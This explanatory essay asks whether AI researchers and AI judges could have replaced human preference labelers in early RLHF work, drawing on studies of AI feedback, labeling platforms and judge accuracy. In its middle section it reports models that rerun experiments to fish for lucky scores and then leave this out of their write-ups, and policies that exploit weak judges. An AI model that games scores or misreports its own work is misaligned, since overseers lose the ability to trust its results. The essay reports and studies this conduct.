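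Avoiding a failed round would have saved about as much time as halving the dataset. In the four-round estimates above, judging and turnaround took 1.5 to 4 weeks per round. Constant attention could have prevented some of the failures in 2019. An automated researcher reading samples all night could have stopped the run with the reversed reward, and might have noticed declines in label quality before a run ended.

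Laboratories could have recruited earlier without AI by hiring labelers while still writing the training software, at the risk of paying them to wait. Twenty people working 40 hours a week at an assumed $20 an hour cost $16,000 a week, so hiring them four weeks early would have cost $64,000. That would be a large addition to a labeling budget but a small expense for OpenAI. The harder problem is that people hired before the task is settled may learn the wrong version of it.

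### Hiring in bulk

In the long estimate, with researchers already ten times as fast, four times as many labelers would have shortened the judging from 7.5 weeks to 1.9 and the whole chain from 14.9 weeks to 9.3.

The InstructGPT labeling team stayed small so that researchers could communicate closely with labelers. Automated researchers would have reduced the need for a small team, since copies of the same system could answer a thousand labelers at once. Their answers might also have been more consistent than those of a group of researchers who disagreed on about a quarter of comparisons.

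Training would have remained a problem. Assuming each recruit needs 10 hours to learn the task, training 36 people would take 360 hours and training 360 would take 3,600, about as many hours as the judging itself may have taken in 2020. Each of the 360 would then make only about 180 comparisons, which leaves little time to improve.

Companies now recruit on a much larger scale, partly with AI. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of an article from The Verge and New York Magazine, follows Katya, a marketing writer who blamed ChatGPT for the loss of her work. She applied to Mercor, which sells training data to AI developers, and an AI called Melvin interviewed her, asking specific questions about her résumé. She got a job offer a few weeks later, but Mercor paused the project two days after she started and soon canceled it. Within days she got another offer, on a Sunday evening,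 and her onboarding call was 45 minutes after she signed the contract.

Katya's second job started so quickly because Mercor had already vetted her. The AI interview may have saved an interviewer's time, but she still waited weeks for her first job. A laboratory in a hurry would probably gain more from a pool of people ready to start than from faster interviews, though this is one worker's experience. Workers in the pool also risk sudden gaps between projects. Katya was saving for a deposit on an apartment when her first project ended.

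Mercor reports that about 30,000 professionals work through its platform each week. According to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026), the company places experts in part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. OpenAI also uses Handshake AI, a job platform that moved into data labeling. A Business Insider report, excerpted in beSpacific's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT*, described one Handshake project for OpenAI that had employed 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers. That is about 75 to 100 times the size of the InstructGPT team. The freelancers followed step-by-step instructions to create tasks based on real occupations.

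OpenAI has found ways to use far more people than it could talk to individually, but the work is different. A farmer or pilot who invents a realistic task draws on their own expertise and doesn't have to learn a researcher's idea of a good summary. People also still do some of the jobs that automated researchers would speed up. In an undated listing for a human data manager, OpenAI wanted someone to gather requirements from research teams and define what would count as success.

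### How good automated researchers are now

A factor of ten is only an assumption, and current AI systems are much better at some research jobs than others. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments, using eight AI research problems in areas including modeling human preferences, which is what a reward model does. The tested model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote and ran the code, with up to 40 hours on one graphics processor. At least two human experts tried each problem under the same conditions.

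Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert attempt on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

The problems were easier to make progress on than OpenAI's in 2019, however, because a program scored each attempt, usually within 10 minutes, and the score reliably predicted the final result. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell to 49% and 40% of its usual level, although with so few problems the drops could have been due to chance. OpenAI's researchers had to use labelers' preferences as their score, and that score turned out to be misleading.

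The models were also worse than experts at judging whether a result was more than noise. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

Epoch AI found a more serious version of this problem when it gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours to devise a new training method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The target was the gain from a recent human-designed method that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of that gain after a correction for slower training, and Fable 5's achieved none of it. Both models reran nearly identical training until luck improved their scores. Fable 5 described the reruns in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them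 only in passing in its write-up. Sol left them out of its write-up.

An automated researcher looking for a high score could have slowed the 2019 project. Labelers liked the copied summaries so much that it might have reported success, whereas the human researchers became suspicious.

Owen and Bye concluded that a person would have to check all of the models' research carefully. If checking takes a fifth of the time the work originally took, s cannot be higher than 5, and at f = 0.6 the project runs at most 1.9 times as fast, instead of 2.2.

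Agents get better results when a program can check their work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Every agent could train a model for half an hour and immediately test it on public benchmarks. In 2020, the summarization researchers had no benchmark they trusted as much as people to judge a summary, so an agent working this way would have spent most of its time waiting for labelers.

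### Human delays in forecasts of AI progress

Arguments that AI will soon speed up its own development usually focus on code, ideas and computing power. Clark (2026) argued in *Import AI 455* that AI had become good enough at programming to automate a major component of AI research. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* assumes that this research consists largely of tasks such as optimizing software, testing training experiments and building interfaces, much of which is software engineering. Its examples do not include collecting judgments from people.

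Post-training, the stage of development that includes RLHF, offers some support for this view. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes how Sol post-trained Luna from a fairly vague prompt. In 2020, a model that could do this would have replaced a good deal of researchers' work, but it would not have produced the human preference comparisons.

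Skeptics object that the evidence comes from work that is easy to check. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues this from two case studies. In tests reported by R&D World, agents worked on the research questions of two unpublished papers, whose authors then reviewed the results. They rejected both attempts, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, and criticized the weak experimental design. Deciding what to ask labelers is similarly open-ended, since researchers have no test for whether a question is the right one.

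Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI asked how much a million AIs better than the best human researchers would accelerate progress, and found that the debate relies on weaker data and assumptions than most people realize. They recommend experiments. Neither side has much data on delays caused by people, so a useful experiment for labeling would be to run the same small project with and without AI researchers and record when each step started and finished.

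Laboratories with the most capable AI researchers still pay for human work on a huge scale. 凤凰网 attributes this to the lack of objective tests outside fields such as programming, where a computer can check whether code runs. AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write detailed criteria for good work in other fields. This indirect evidence makes it hard to argue that human input no longer matters, but a company can buy a great deal of data without having to wait for it.

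Forecasts can depend heavily on their assumptions about research speed. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into the AI Futures Model, which projects when AI will far surpass people, the median date moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They called this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that progress on small problems with quick scores carries over to research at the leading laboratories.

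Their central idea is that choosing experiments better works like having more computing power. For RLHF, it might also work like having more labels. If a researcher as good as Opus 5.5 could have stretched labels by the same factor of 2.3, the 2020 project would have needed about 28,000 comparisons instead of 65,000, and the judging would have taken 1.6 to 3.3 weeks. Nobody has tested whether the factor applies to labels. A researcher who gets a score every 10 minutes can learn from hundreds of attempts, while the 2020 team had four rounds of labels to learn what to ask for next.

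## Whether AI judgments could have replaced the labelers

The automatic judges available in 2019 and 2020 could not have replaced OpenAI's labelers, because they were no better than guessing at some of the most important comparisons. By 2023, a large language model's choices between summaries could be used to train a policy that people liked as much as one trained on human labels. With such a model in 2020, the summarization project might have needed only a few thousand human comparisons, few enough for the researchers to make themselves.

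### Automatic judges in 2019 and 2020

OpenAI had a cheap alternative to labelers for the cheerful style. In a 2019 simulation, Ziegler and colleagues replaced labelers with a small network they had trained on Amazon product reviews to predict whether a review was positive or negative. They used its output, the log odds that a text was positive, as a reward.

They also compared a policy trained with this reward to one trained on 5,000 human labels, and labelers preferred the latter 77% of the time. The same workforce had supplied the training labels, which gave that policy an advantage, but the gap is large. The network had learned to recognize satisfied customers, which only partly prepared it to recognize a cheerful scene in a novel. It also hadn't been trained to follow OpenAI's rule that offensive text counted as negative.

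In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues checked how well several automatic measures predicted labelers' choices between summaries. One was ROUGE, which measures word overlap. Another was the probability a summary received from a model trained to imitate human summaries, on the theory that better summaries should receive higher probabilities.

ROUGE matched labelers about 57% of the time when both summaries came from imitation models. On summaries from a policy trained with human feedback, it matched them about 50% of the time, which is chance. The probability measure did no better on those summaries, and computing it with a larger model didn't reliably help. The reward model trained on human labels matched labelers 62% of the time, about as often as two labelers agreed on similar comparisons.

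A judge for RLHF has to keep distinguishing better outputs from worse ones as the policy improves. ROUGE could no longer do this once the policy had improved, and if a judge picks the better of two outputs only half the time, its labels provide no information, no matter how many are collected.

The larger reward model also worked on news articles, although it had learned only from Reddit posts. It agreed with labelers on 66.5% of news comparisons, about as often as labelers agreed with each other (66.9%). So by the end of the project OpenAI had a good automatic judge of summaries, but building it took about 65,000 human comparisons.

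The automatic measures in that test did not include asking a language model directly which summary was better. OpenAI had GPT-3 by then, but it followed instructions poorly, and later experiments found that weaker models are much worse judges.

### How a language model labels a comparison

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges on OpenAI's 2020 summarization data. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The judges, from Google's PaLM 2 family of language models, labeled each pair of summaries.

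1. The researchers gave the judge instructions, a Reddit post and two summaries, and asked it to explain which summary was better.
2. They added the explanation to the prompt and asked for a final answer, "1" or "2". They recorded the probability the judge gave to each answer and rescaled the two to add up to 1.
3. They repeated the process with the summaries in the opposite order and averaged the results.
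4. They trained a reward model on these averages and trained the policy against it, as in RLHF.

Suppose the judge gives Summary A a 75% chance of being better when A comes first and 55% when it comes second. The average is 65%. Write d for A's reward minus B's. The loss for this pair is

loss = −0.65 log σ(d) − 0.35 log σ(−d)

which is smallest when σ(d) = 0.65, or d is about 0.62. With an ordinary human label for A, the loss would keep shrinking as d grew. The AI label therefore tells the reward model how strong the preference should be as well as which summary won.

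Averaging over both orders also protects against a judge that favors whichever summary comes first. If the judge gives the first summary 80% regardless of content, each summary averages 50% and the label is an even split.

Larger judges matched human choices much more often. The smallest PaLM 2 model matched them 62.7% of the time, the next 73.8% and the largest 78.0%. Lee and colleagues noted that the top score was slightly above OpenAI's published agreement rates for people. But they tested the judges only on comparisons where the labeler felt highly confident, so the judges had an easier task.

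Asking the largest model for an explanation raised its score by about a point. Worked examples, which OpenAI had relied on to train people, didn't help with summaries. The model scored 77.4% with detailed instructions and no examples, and 69.8% with eight examples. The researchers suspected that the model could already do the task without examples and that adding them was a distraction.

### Results with AI feedback, 2022 to 2024

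Anthropic used AI feedback for part of an assistant's training in *Constitutional AI*, published in December 2022. The researchers wrote 16 principles about harmlessness. They started with a model trained on human labels to be helpful, gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and had it criticize and rewrite its own answers according to the principles. They then trained a new model to imitate the rewritten answers.

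A language model then compared pairs of the new model's answers, judging each pair by a randomly chosen principle. This produced 182,831 comparisons. Anthropic's labelers made 4,400 a week in the last weeks of their earlier project, and at that pace people would have needed about 42 weeks.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm. The comparison put the second assistant at somewhat of a disadvantage, because Anthropic had collected its labels when labelers were rewarding evasive answers. The crowdworkers in the new evaluation had instructions to prefer answers that explained an objection over ones that dodged the question. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from giving the AI judge better instructions.

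Anthropic tried AI feedback partly so that its researchers could change the question without collecting new human labels each time. When overtrained models became harsh, or answered most hostile prompts with "you are valid, valued, and cared for", the researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. With human labelers, a similar change could have meant revising the instructions and waiting for another batch of labels.

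Anthropic still used 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested AI judges on many kinds of instructions, much as in InstructGPT. Its main judge was a pool of 13 simulated labelers, made by giving different prompts to several OpenAI models. The pool agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another crowdworker. A thousand comparisons cost $300 from crowdworkers and $12 from the pool. GPT-4, one of the models, agreed with people about as often when used alone with a single prompt.

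The table compares policies trained on human labels with policies trained on AI labels. People judged all the results. The last row gives the share of answers they preferred to those of an older OpenAI model. The AI labels for that row came from GPT-4 alone.

| Study and measure | Starting model | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues: summaries preferred to the starting model's | | 73% | 71% |
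| Lee and colleagues: helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | | 64% | 63% |
| Lee and colleagues: replies judged harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |
| Dubois and colleagues: answers preferred to the older model's | 44% | 55% | 50% |

When people compared summaries side by side, they preferred those from the policy trained on AI labels as often as those from the policy trained on human labels. Training on both kinds of labels together was no better than training on human labels alone.

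The AlpacaFarm result is less favorable. GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, but its labels produced only about half the improvement that human labels did. The five-point gap between the policies trained on the two sets of labels is about twice its standard error, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger. Even so, similar agreement rates don't guarantee equally useful labels.

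An AI judge can also be useful without being very accurate, because random mistakes partly cancel, as they do with human labels. Lee and colleagues trained a policy on labels from the smallest PaLM 2 model, which matched human preferences 62.7% of the time. People preferred the policy's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time, compared with 71% when the labels came from the largest model.

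AlpacaFarm was designed mainly to let researchers develop training methods on simulated labels before buying real ones. The ranking of 11 systems with simulated labels and evaluations almost matched their ranking with human ones (a correlation of 0.98). A team could therefore debug its software and choose a method while it was still hiring labelers. Labeling would then delay the project less, even if the final model needed human labels.

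Such a rehearsal has to include human inconsistency. With a single GPT-4 judge, policies appeared to keep improving however hard the researchers trained them, while with human labels quality eventually fell. Dubois and colleagues reproduced this decline by using the pool of 13 judges and reversing a quarter of its choices at random. The noisy labels were good for choosing a method but bad for training a finished model, since a policy trained on them scored 43%, about the same as the starting model.

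### Mistakes that more labels do not fix

AI judges tend to favor answers that are longer, appear in a particular position or come from models like themselves. Reversing the order of the answers corrects for position bias, but the length and style biases have no equally simple fix. AlpacaFarm's simulated judges, all based on OpenAI models, chose GPT-4's answers over the older model's 79% of the time, while people chose them 70% of the time. The judges may have favored a style similar to their own, or detected strengths that crowdworkers missed.

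People prefer longer answers too, and training can strengthen that preference. When an edit had improved a summary by shortening it, OpenAI's labelers chose the edited version 76% of the time, but the larger 2020 reward model chose it only 63% of the time.

Adding a few human labels to a biased AI judge's labels does little to correct the bias in the data. Suppose an AI judge chooses the longer answer in 70% of pairs and people choose it in 55%. If a laboratory mixes 1,000 human labels with 100,000 AI labels, the combined labels favor the longer answer 69.9% of the time.

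Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, use the human labels to measure the bias instead. The AI judge also labels the 1,000 pairs that people have judged. In this example, it chooses the longer answer 15 percentage points more often than people do, so the laboratory can subtract 15 points from the figure for the full AI dataset. The actual method applies the correction to the training loss:

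corrected loss = loss on AI-labeled pairs − (loss on human-labeled pairs using AI labels − loss on the same pairs using human labels)

If different models wrote the answers in the two datasets, the method also gives more weight to human-labeled pairs that resemble the AI-labeled ones. In tests on sentiment, summarization and short dialogues, it nearly matched the results of training entirely on human labels.

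A weak judge can also fail because the policy learns to exploit it. In one test on stories and experiment plans, Ye and Benton used an unaided copy of the small model as the judge. Quality, as measured by a much stronger model, rose at first and then fell. Even at the best point, training had achieved only 8% of the possible improvement on stories and 39% on plans. Lee and colleagues had more success with a small judge on summaries, perhaps because comparing two short summaries of a post is easier than assessing a 1,000-word story.

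### Using AI and human judges together

AI judges have improved since 2023. In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) tested several on five preference datasets. GPT-5 with reasoning mode on matched the reference labels 85.7% of the time on average. The labels in some of the datasets, such as JudgeLM, came largely from GPT-4, so this figure only partly measures agreement with people.

The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.6 write 80 short programs that scored answers using rules, such as checking whether the text stayed on topic. They kept the most accurate programs for each dataset, fewer than 20, and combined their votes. These committees averaged 78.1% and ran about 50 times as fast as some mid-sized language models. OpenAI had no formula this good in 2020. An automated researcher might have written one, although Huang and colleagues needed 500 labeled examples per dataset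 to choose and combine the programs.

Other methods send the hardest comparisons to people. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o label a whole dataset and trained a reward model on the labels. They kept a label if the reward model scored the preferred response much higher than the other, and reversed it if the score was much lower, assuming the label was probably wrong. People labeled some of the remaining pairs, starting with those whose labels were most likely to be wrong. The researchers then trained a new reward model and repeated the process.

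On Reddit summaries, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% after people labeled 7% of the data. On Anthropic's assistant data, it rose from 74.7% to 89.6% after they labeled 6%. Without any human labels, accuracy was about 75% on both after five rounds of the process. Having people label randomly chosen pairs helped much less than having them label the same number of hard ones.

If that saving had been available in 2020, OpenAI would have needed people to label about 4,500 of its 64,832 comparisons, or 7%. At the three to six minutes per comparison assumed earlier, this would have taken roughly 225 to 450 hours. Six researchers could have done it in one or two weeks each, without hiring and training labelers or building a labeling website. The researchers would still have wanted outsiders to judge the finished models.

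The true saving would probably have been smaller. An accuracy of 88% is far above the rate at which two people agree on such summaries, so the test labels must have been more consistent than ordinary human labels. Xu and colleagues also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge to compare each finished policy with the starting model. It preferred the policy trained with 7% human labels 62.3% of the time, and the policy trained entirely on human labels 60.2% of the time.

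Sometimes hard cases are better sent to an AI judge. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* that reward models trained on human preferences did poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, while strong AI judges that reasoned before answering did better. Because those judges are slow and expensive, the researchers used them only when the reward model was uncertain.

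Another way to reduce the number of labelers is to learn more from each label. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the results of conventional RLHF with 200,000. Their algorithm updates the reward model and the policy as labels arrive and uses the reward model's uncertainty to choose what to ask about next. By extrapolation, they expect a thousandfold gain in label efficiency at a million labels. Their method also returns to collecting labels online, which OpenAI stopped doing after 2019.

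*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) describes a way to combine AI and expert labels that guarantees, with high probability, a small overall error. It treats AI labels alone as inadequate where quality is critical, such as in medical diagnosis. A guarantee about error is harder to interpret for preferences, because two careful people can disagree without either being wrong.

### The circularity objection

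One objection to this evidence is that the AI judges were themselves developed using human labels. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with RLHF by the time AlpacaFarm used it as a judge, and Anthropic's constitutional method began with a model trained on human comparisons. If good AI judges exist only because people first made hundreds of thousands of comparisons, their performance isn't evidence that the first laboratory to try RLHF could have done without human labelers.

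The objection is historically strong, but it may be possible to make an AI judge without human comparisons. Lee and colleagues used versions of PaLM 2 that Google had trained to follow instructions but not with reinforcement learning. Anthropic's main feedback model had only been pretrained, and its prompt included a few examples of the labeling task. Both laboratories still depended on people, who wrote the examples and much of the pretraining text, but neither needed a workforce comparing outputs to get a usable judge. OpenAI may mainly have lacked a more capable model in 2020.

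A hypothetical automated researcher that could design RLHF experiments, write the training code and interpret the results could surely also read a Reddit post and choose the better of two summaries. If thousands of copies could run at once, they could label 65,000 pairs in hours, so it would make little sense to imagine them waiting several weeks for people to do this simpler job.

This reply works best for tasks like summarization, and it makes the hypothetical unrealistic as an alternative history of 2020. A system that can carry out a research project on request already follows instructions, which is what InstructGPT's developers were trying to achieve. If such a system had existed, OpenAI would have had much less reason to develop RLHF for that purpose. The hypothetical is more useful as a guide to future projects in which researchers want to train a model on something new and already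 have capable AI judges.

The researchers would also have needed to check how often the AI judge agreed with people, which they could have done fairly quickly for summaries. If a judge matched people 73% of the time, a test on 400 comparisons would measure that rate with a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points and take 20 to 40 hours of human work. A judge tested this way could have replaced most of the labeling in 2020, but the researchers would still have had to agree on what made a good summary before they could grade the judge.

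A random sample can miss rare or unexpected failures. Letting an automated researcher grade outputs from a model it trained would be especially risky, because AI judges favor their own style and some automated researchers have already picked lucky results to improve their scores. A separate judge would help, but two models trained on similar data may miss the same errors.

### Supplying judgment and deciding what people want

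Whether a model can replace a labeler also depends on why the labeler's opinion counts. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible reasons. Labelers may extend the designers' own judgment, provide independent evidence about some fact, or have their own authority, as representatives of the public, to decide what a model should do.

The labelers in the 2020 summarization project acted as an extension of the researchers. An AI judge that reliably applied the researchers' standards would have done the same job without taking away anyone's say in the result.

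Labels collected as evidence of what people prefer are harder to replace with AI judgments. WebGPT, for example, used some untrained contractors to learn what ordinary readers found useful. A model can predict this, but its predictions need occasional checking against real readers' judgments, particularly for new kinds of answers.

If labelers have authority, a model's accuracy in predicting their judgments isn't enough to justify replacing them. A model might correctly predict how 95% of voters will vote, but using its predictions instead of holding an election would still deprive people of their vote. The same applies to questions such as how an assistant should discuss religion or when it should refuse a request. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that, on questions where people disagree, laboratories should include members of the affected groups in defining good behavior and hire them as labelers.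 OpenAI chose the team of about 40 InstructGPT labelers partly because they agreed with its researchers. The team therefore had a weak claim to represent the public, and replacing it with a model would have lost less legitimacy than this argument might suggest.

Coyne recommends dividing labeling into separate questions and choosing the right kind of judge for each. For an answer about medicine, a laboratory could have an AI judge clarity, doctors judge accuracy, and a broad group of patients judge how much the assistant should tell someone who hasn't asked. Lee and colleagues favor AI feedback but argue that trained human experts should set the standard in medicine, law and employment.

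People can exercise authority without comparing outputs one by one. Anthropic's researchers said they chose their 16 principles ad hoc, and thought a larger group should revise such principles in future. Many people could read and debate a page of principles, which they could not do with 180,000 separate comparisons. But a serious public consultation could easily take longer than the few months that labelers may have added to OpenAI's projects, and faster researchers could do little to shorten the consultation.
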